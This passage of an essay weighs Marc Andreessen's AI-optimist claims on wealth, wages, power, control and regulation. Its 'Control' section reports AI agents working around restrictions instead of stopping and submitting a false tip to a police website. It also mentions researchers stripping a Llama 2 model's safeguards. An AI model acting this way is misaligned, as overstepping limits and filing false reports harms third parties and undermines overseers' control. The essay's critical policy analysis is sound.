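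a16z promises everyone a mentor in software, but it is building the Academy around mentors in person. That isn't hypocritical, because the Academy's students will use AI constantly, and some of their assignments will be too hard to solve without it. Advice on starting a company is now nearly free, but introductions to Nadella will stay scarce because his time is limited. If everyone gets good advice, contacts like these could matter more than they do now.

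### Wealth

Andreessen's main evidence about wealth is one figure from the manifesto, where he wrote that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the economic value it creates and the other 98% goes to society as what economists call social surplus. He called innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

The number comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) by William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize. Nordhaus asked how much profit firms earn from innovation beyond the normal return on their investment. If innovators kept most of the savings from their inventions, profits would rise sharply whenever productivity grew quickly. In American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, profits hardly rose at such times, and most of the savings reached buyers through lower prices. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7% of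 the gain at first, and that their share shrank by about a fifth each year as rivals copied them, while society kept benefiting. Over the whole life of an innovation, the innovators' share came to 2.2%.

The estimate is an average for a whole economy over half a century, so it is a poor guide to any one industry. AI companies might keep less, because rivals often catch up within months, but they might also keep more. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a handful of firms that increasingly control the chips and data that AI needs, and business customers who complain that switching suppliers is expensive. Nordhaus also left out the normal return on capital. AI companies are spending enormous sums on data centres, and if the investment pays off, their owners will collect that return on top of the 2%.

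Early evidence on AI supports Andreessen. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. From the answers, they estimated that it had been worth $97 billion more to users in 2024 than they paid for it. The leading AI companies had earned about $7 billion in revenue from American users. People's answers to such questions are imprecise, but not enough to account for such a large difference.

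Even if Andreessen's ratio holds, it doesn't show that AI will leave wealth evenly spread. Suppose AI creates $10 trillion of value in a year. If 98% of it were spread equally over 8 billion people, each would get about $1,225. If five firms split the other 2%, each would get $40 billion, more than 30 million times as much as one person. If the firms kept 10% instead, each would get $200 billion, five times as much as before, while each person's share would fall by only about 8%, to $1,125.

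The equal split is also a generous assumption. By Microsoft's measure, about a billion people use AI. If the whole 98% went to them, they would get nearly $10,000 each and everyone else would get nothing. But people who never use a chatbot would still gain something from cheaper goods and better-run clinics, so the actual split would fall somewhere between these two cases.

A firm also receives its $40 billion as money, whereas a user's $1,225 consists mostly of better answers and saved time, which can't be spent on anything else. For comparison, the campaign-finance group OpenSecrets estimated that the 2024 US federal elections cost about $16 billion in total. So even if Andreessen is right that users take nearly all the value, a few owners can still gain enough to influence governments.

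Most people live on wages, so AI's effect on wages matters more to them than its effect on prices. Andreessen argues that technology makes workers more productive, and competing employers then have to pay them more. Prices also fall, he says, which leaves people with money to spend on new things that somebody has to make. He considers the fear of mass unemployment a fallacy because it assumes there is a fixed amount of work. There is some early support for his view in software, where AI now writes a great deal of code. Microsoft found that the number of software developers in the United States still rose by 8.5% in 2025, to a record 2.2 million.

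The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo agree that technology can raise wages in this way, but they argue that it can also push them down. When a machine takes over a task, output per worker can rise while employers' need for workers falls. For example, an agency might have ten translators who produce 100 pages a day. If AI lets one of them produce all 100, output per translator is ten times higher, but the agency has no reason to keep the other nine unless customers want far more pages. Translators' wages will hold up only if demand grows enough or if new kinds of work appear that people still do better than machines. This has usually happened in the past, but the theory doesn't imply that it always will.

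Andreessen also considered what would happen if AI replaced all human labour. He expected the prices of existing goods to fall to almost nothing, producing a "material utopia", and in the manifesto he argued that comparative advantage would still guarantee high employment. This is the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. It implies that people could find something to do, but it doesn't guarantee them any particular level of pay. If a machine can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for 50 cents, and companies can keep adding machines, no employer will pay a person much more than that. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo modelled an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In this model, wages end up tied to the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker, and labour's share of national income falls towards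 zero.

People in that world would benefit from cheap goods, but they would still need income to pay for land and energy. They could own shares in the AI companies, or the state could tax the owners and support everyone else. Andreessen, who rejects a universal basic income, can avoid the problem as long as AI mainly helps people do their jobs, which is how he described it to Rogan in May 2026. If AI replaces them, they will depend on political decisions about how to share the proceeds.

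### Power

Andreessen's promise of AI helpers for leaders is good news if leaders make bad decisions mainly because they lack information. Alan Jacobs, commenting on a passage about AI advisers reducing bloodshed in war, objected that some leaders want to kill large numbers of people and would use better advice to do so.

Better helpers for everyone could still leave an ordinary citizen weaker than before, because in a dispute it matters how good your adviser is compared with the other side's. If a large landlord has lawyers and a tenant fighting eviction has nobody, a free helper for each of them probably narrows the gap. But if the landlord can buy more computing power and learn from thousands of earlier cases, the gap could grow even as the tenant gets better advice than ever. Equal access may not be enough either, since the struggling Kenyan business owners did worse with the same AI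 adviser that helped stronger firms.

Andreessen expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", and he understands that whoever controls it will have great power. He warned that a small group of "partisan social engineers" was trying to decide how it may operate, meaning activists and officials who want to restrict what AI may say. But if a small group with that much influence is dangerous, a few companies with the same influence seem dangerous too, even if they own the servers.

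A company that advises people also has its own interests. A lawyer owes the client a legal duty of loyalty, while the maker of a general chatbot normally promises only what is in its terms of service. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements for Americans on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans, and said that advertisers would not influence the answers. Even if it keeps that promise, it has a reason to hold users' attention and learn what they might buy. R Street Institute describes a related kind of lock-in, in which a company that knows more about you can serve you better and make more money from you, so you lose more by leaving.

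Andreessen would reply that unhappy customers can leave and that markets prevent monopolies. Open-weight models strengthen this reply, since a person or a school can run one privately and no company can change it afterwards. Most people will probably never do so, but a company has to treat its customers better if it knows they could.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose power even if every helper did what its owner wanted. Governments serve ordinary people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers who earn wages. This gives people leverage, because they can strike, quit or refuse to obey. If AI does more of this work, institutions will lose a practical reason to care what people want, even if elections continue. Each replacement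 can look sensible, because an organisation that keeps people in the job will lose to a competitor that uses AI. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to shape laws and culture.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can therefore neglect their citizens. But Norway stayed a democracy after growing rich on oil, because it already had strong institutions. Citizens might likewise use their votes now to secure a share of AI's profits, and their own AI helpers might warn them if they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also requires AI to replace people in most important roles, which hasn't happened. Still, giving everyone a chatbot wouldn't refute the argument, because people can get excellent advice and lose their bargaining power anyway.

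### Control

The arguments about power concern which people will control AI. Andreessen's third premise requires that someone fully control it, but his critics also doubt that anyone will. In the June essay, he wrote that AI "doesn't have goals" because it isn't alive, and then compared it to a toaster.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a reply to this essay on 13 June 2023, a week after it appeared. He called the claim that you will completely control any system you build "obviously false", and thought that Andreessen, as a programmer, should know that. One of his examples was Chernobyl, where the reactor got out of control even though it had no wishes of its own and the scientists who built the plant did not want a meltdown.

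The toaster is also a poor comparison for the AI of 2026. A chess program isn't alive, but it has a goal in the practical sense that if you block its route to checkmate, it will look for another. A toaster has one routine and does nothing new when something stops it. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and use tools such as web browsers, are much more like the chess program.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and everyday work inside the company. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

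These incidents don't suggest that Claude wanted to hurt anyone, and Anthropic judged that they had done very little harm. The false tip was marked as spam. People could still stop the system, as Andreessen would expect, and Anthropic did so by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But Anthropic first had to find out what Claude had done, and the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

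## Does regulation protect incumbents and cost lives?

Andreessen thinks outside rules do more harm than the problems they address, though they look like an obvious remedy when a company can take two months to detect and report what its own AI did. His fourth premise is that rules mainly protect incumbents and that the delay they cause kills people. These two claims need separate evidence, because a rule could protect incumbents without killing anyone, and an honest but slow regulator could cause many deaths.

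### Baptists and Bootleggers

Andreessen took his theory of regulation from the economist Bruce Yandle, who began reviewing proposed federal rules in 1976. Yandle expected to teach regulators some economics, but he found that many already knew it, and that companies were sometimes afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. He explained this in a 1983 magazine article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they oppose drinking, which gives the laws a respectable justification, and bootleggers support them because they make more money when their legal competitors have to close.

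In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" as the bootleggers. He added that the bootleggers win. This goes further than Yandle, whose article ended by observing that after a century of agitation the saloon was still there and usually open on Sundays.

The argument has four steps: rules bring costs that hardly vary with a firm's size, such as lawyers and audits; large firms bear these costs more easily; they therefore ask for rules; and the rules they get serve them. Suppose compliance costs $1 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a startup with $10 million in sales, but 0.01% for a firm with $10 billion. But if the law exempts small firms, the startup pays nothing and the argument fails at the second step.

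Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, is good evidence for the first two steps. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after it took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology vendors and Google's relative share grew. Google had not asked for the law. Rules can help incumbents even when nobody designed them to, so a regulator has to watch for this effect.

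Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He argues that the big banks co-opted it and are now "much, much larger". McCune (2025), who runs government affairs at a16z, makes the same argument in *The Precautionary Empire* and adds that more than a thousand community banks have closed since.

These facts are broadly right, but Dodd-Frank explains only part of them. JPMorgan Chase has nearly doubled its assets since 2008, but it had already bought two failing institutions, Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, before the Act passed. Citigroup has grown more slowly than inflation. The number of insured American banks fell by about 3% a year between 1984 and 2010 and by nearly 4% a year from then to 2024, so most of the decline looks like the continuation of an old trend.

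The better evidence for Andreessen is that hardly anyone opened a new bank after 2010. But the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three quarters of the drop in new banks without any new rules. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, did tell investors in 2015 that regulation had raised the barriers to entry in his industry.

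Dodd-Frank also put its heaviest requirements on the largest banks. Silicon Valley Bank, which served startups, lobbied to escape them, and Congress relaxed them for banks of its size in 2018. The bank collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review partly blamed weaker supervision. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) pointed out that the year's banking crisis did not begin at the "too big to fail" banks.

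### Who wanted the AI rules?

In 2023 the theory seemed to fit AI well. Altman had just asked senators for a licensing agency, and Andreessen said on a podcast that big companies wanted a government-protected cartel. When Confino asked which companies he meant, a16z declined to name any. Andreessen was on the board of Meta, one of the biggest tech companies.

The fights that followed went differently.

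| Measure | Supporters | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Elon Musk, safety groups; Anthropic cautiously, after changes | a16z, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic, safety groups | a16z, technology trade groups | Became law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Safety groups; OpenAI and Anthropic once the governor had narrowed it | a16z, technology trade groups | Became law |
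| Federal pre-emption of state AI laws (2025–26) | a16z, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Anthropic (against the 2025 version), many state officials | Senate rejected a moratorium 99–1; Trump ordered legal challenges to state laws |

SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks, pay for outside audits and accept some liability. The final bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or to versions of them that someone had spent more than $10 million adapting. It did not ban open-weight models, although liability might have discouraged a company from releasing one. McCune describes the bill as a ban on open source that could have applied to hobbyists. An early draft did cover any model that performed as well as one trained with a huge amount of computing, and cheaper models might eventually have met that test.

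SB 53 is milder, requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's final law has the same threshold. For a company just over the threshold, a $1 million compliance bill would be 0.2% of revenue.

Three of the largest AI companies fought the strictest bill, and the laws that passed spare startups. An optimist could answer that big companies oppose California's rules because they would rather write federal ones themselves. The R Street Institute, drawing on its analyst Adam Thierer, describes how lawmakers who lack expertise might turn to the firms they mean to regulate, so that "well-meaning guardrails" end up protecting those firms from competitors. There is also a reasonable case for federal pre-emption of state laws. State lawmakers introduced more than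 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and fifty different sets of rules would hurt small companies most.

Anthropic fits the theory better than its rivals because it is a large company that supports rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that SB 53 exempts small firms and that startups are among the company's best customers. That is a good answer to the charge of crushing startups, but Anthropic could still gain from regulation even if it is sincere. A company that already publishes safety plans loses little when the law makes its competitors do so, and a reputation for caution helps it sell to nervous businesses.

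Campaign money also crosses the line Andreessen drew between startups and incumbents. In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, or "Little Tech", and warned of incumbents who "wire the government" against them. They promised to judge politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party. A year later, a16z helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict AI rules. Its donors include Andreessen, Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, the best-known AI company, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. The network targeted Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act.

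The industry got little for its money. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the midterm elections and pro-safety groups did well, though AI seemed to decide few races. McCune attributes the demand for rules to well-funded advocacy networks rather than everyday Americans. Safety groups do have rich donors, including Anthropic, which gave one group $20 million. But only 26% of voters have positive feelings about AI and 46% have negative ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so politicians can see that rules are popular without hearing it from lobbyists.

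### Licensing without a law

President Trump, whom Andreessen had endorsed, came closest to creating the licensing system Andreessen feared. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order telling national security agencies to build a secret test of how well AI models can hack. Developers could then volunteer unreleased models for review, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

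Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the administration's framework for AI models as licensing in practice. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

No AI company seems to have sought this, and it hit two market leaders. Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system arbitrary and suggested that officials were partly punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel over military uses of Claude. That supports Andreessen's distrust of government more than his theory of who profits from regulation. Still, secret criteria favor companies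 that can afford people in Washington, and the vetted customers got GPT-5.6 before their competitors. A published law with a revenue threshold would be easier on startups.

### Doctors, lawyers and teachers

Professions can be incumbents too. Andreessen blames inequality on housing, education and health care, which he says resist new technology because government intervenes in them most. He has evidence on his side. A 2015 report from Barack Obama's White House concluded that licensing raises prices and that most studies found no gain in quality. The rules on practising law restrict even free legal help. The non-profit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to advise New Yorkers whom debt collectors were suing. It won a court order allowing this in 2022, but an appeals court threw the order out in 2025.

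Weakening the doctors' monopoly might not make care cheap, though. When Andreessen said in July 2026 that AI was already the better doctor, the investor Mark Cuban replied by pointing to the health conglomerates. UnitedHealth, for example, owns a huge insurer and employs or works with tens of thousands of physicians. A company like that could use AI to do some of the physicians' work and keep the savings.

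A lawsuit that month accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a license and asks a California court to halt Health in ChatGPT until independent auditors have checked that it is safe. The plaintiff, Scott Winters, is a former pastor, not a doctor protecting his profession. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) reports his allegation that GPT-4o dismissed his dizziness as "not something dangerous", and that he put off treatment for about six weeks before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. OpenAI launched the feature the day after he sued, with newer models. His case isn't evidence of how those models perform, but a request for an outside audit is reasonable when the company itself warns that ChatGPT can get medical questions wrong.

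Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI therapy, while letting licensed therapists use AI for administrative work. The state's social workers' association supported the law, so its backers included Bootleggers, who gain from less competition, as well as Baptists. People in crisis are easy to harm and may not recognise bad advice, which is a strong reason for some rule, but a ban also keeps out tools like Therabot, which did well in its trial. Utah instead requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies do with users' data. In January 2026 it also let the company Doctronic use AI to renew some prescriptions, with physicians checking the first 250 in each class of medicine. McCune recommends supervised experiments of this kind, which provide evidence about safety without letting a profession decide whether it should face competition.

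Schools have been stricter. In September 2026 New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* Teachers have an interest in keeping AI from replacing them, but in 2025 the American Federation of Teachers took $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train its members to use AI. A union would be unlikely to do that if it wanted to keep the technology out. The districts also have reasonable grounds for caution, since Turkish pupils given an ordinary chatbot did worse on their exam. But unless the districts make exceptions, their pupils also lose the kind of teacher-led lessons that worked in Sierra Leone.

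### Is delay a form of murder?

Andreessen's claim that delay kills has some historical support. His favourite example is nuclear power. He puts much of the blame for stopping it on the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until it is shown to be safe. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, then at NASA, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels, which pollute the air. More reactors would presumably have prevented more deaths.

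To call slowing AI down "a form of murder", Andreessen has to assume that AI's benefits are certain, that preventing a rescue is the same as killing, and that moving fast doesn't itself cause deaths.

Nobody knows the benefits of a medical product in advance, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. Suppose an AI triage tool has an 80% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 20% chance of causing 3,000 deaths a year, and that nobody would notice the harm in the first year. Releasing it immediately saves an average of 200 lives in that year (800 minus 600). Testing it for six months and releasing it only if it works saves 400 (half of the 800). If the chance of harm is only 5%, immediate release saves 800 and waiting saves 475. Delay can save lives or lose them, and we can't know which without estimating the risks of both releasing the tool and waiting.

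The second assumption is stronger than it looks. A regulator who blocks a good treatment stops other people from providing it, which is worse than merely failing to help. But murder normally requires an intention to kill, and an official who waits for trial results is trying to prevent deaths. Anyone who blames the official despite those good intentions should also blame a well-meaning investor whose product kills someone.

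Pixel Envy pointed out that in the manifesto Andreessen condemns deaths from delay but not deaths from a lack of oversight. The standard example of the latter is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at its drug regulator, kept asking for more data.

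Fortune doubted that anyone was calling for slower AI in science and medicine. That was fair in 2023, when the best-known proposal was a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. It is less convincing now, because many people get medical answers from general models, and a pause on those would slow medicine too. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, however, require reports and plans, which should do little to delay cures.

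Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for a different kind of optimism in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a reply to Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees that delay does great harm and that America's drug regulator is too cautious. But he thinks the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that maximising profit won't lead to the right one. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar power became cheap after decades of deliberate support.

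Buterin calls his programme d/acc, for defensive (or decentralised, or democratic) acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as rapid vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Good defences reduce the need for coercion. A city with clean air and quick vaccines, for example, has less reason to impose lockdowns. In a later interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he argued that powers protected by the sea have tended to value freedom more than those on the open steppe.

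Andreessen also wants AI used for defence, and Buterin shares his fear of giving a small group secret powers. They disagree about whether defences will develop in time on their own. The weakness in Buterin's position is that many tools help both attackers and defenders. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help people fix or exploit them. He has accepted that d/acc may not be enough, and in 2025 he suggested legal liability for AI harms and, as a last resort, a temporary worldwide cut in available computing power.

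### Open-weight models

The distinction between defence and attack matters most for open-weight models, for which Andreessen wants "no regulatory barriers". His case for competition is good, because a startup that can download a strong model doesn't depend on OpenAI's prices or permission, and a licensing system could easily make free release impossible.

Publishing a model is risky because the company can't take it back once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. In 2023 researchers did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A year later, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an earlier Llama model for military use. Andreessen wants both unrestricted release and victory over China, and this case suggests the two can conflict. He can reply that if American companies don't publish open models, the world will build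 on Chinese ones.

For most open-weight models, the benefits probably outweigh the risks. The US Commerce Department's technology-policy agency concluded in July 2024 that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended watching for new risks. But a blanket exemption would also cover a future model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Testing only the most capable models before release would affect very few open-weight developers.

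a16z's general formula is to regulate the use of AI, not its development. This works for fraud, where police can punish the user and the victim can get money back. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed a16z's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, for The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, objected that some harms from secret research could be irreversible, so that only prevention would help.

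### Andreessen's own interest

Andreessen wrote that anyone who takes a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger. Alan Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as support and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. He then asked why Andreessen never examined his own motives, since Andreessen gets richer if AI succeeds. Yandle's theory applies equally to campaigns against rules. In this one, e/acc's believers would be the Baptists and a firm with shares in hundreds of startups would be the Bootlegger.

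Andreessen partly answers this in the essay, where he openly says that he backs AI companies. He also says that questioning people's motives isn't enough and that arguments should be judged on their merits. That standard applies to salaried safety researchers as much as to him.

Perault gave a fuller answer on The Cognitive Revolution, which belongs to a podcast network that a16z had bought. He said the firm does not want total deregulation, because its funds last ten years and a boom that ended in scandal and a market crash would cost it money. That gives a16z a reason to care about safety, but only about harms that reduce its own returns within the decade. An investor can lose only what it put in, however much damage a product does to other people, and venture funds make most of their money from a few enormous successes. a16z therefore has reason to accept risks that the people exposed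 to them might refuse.
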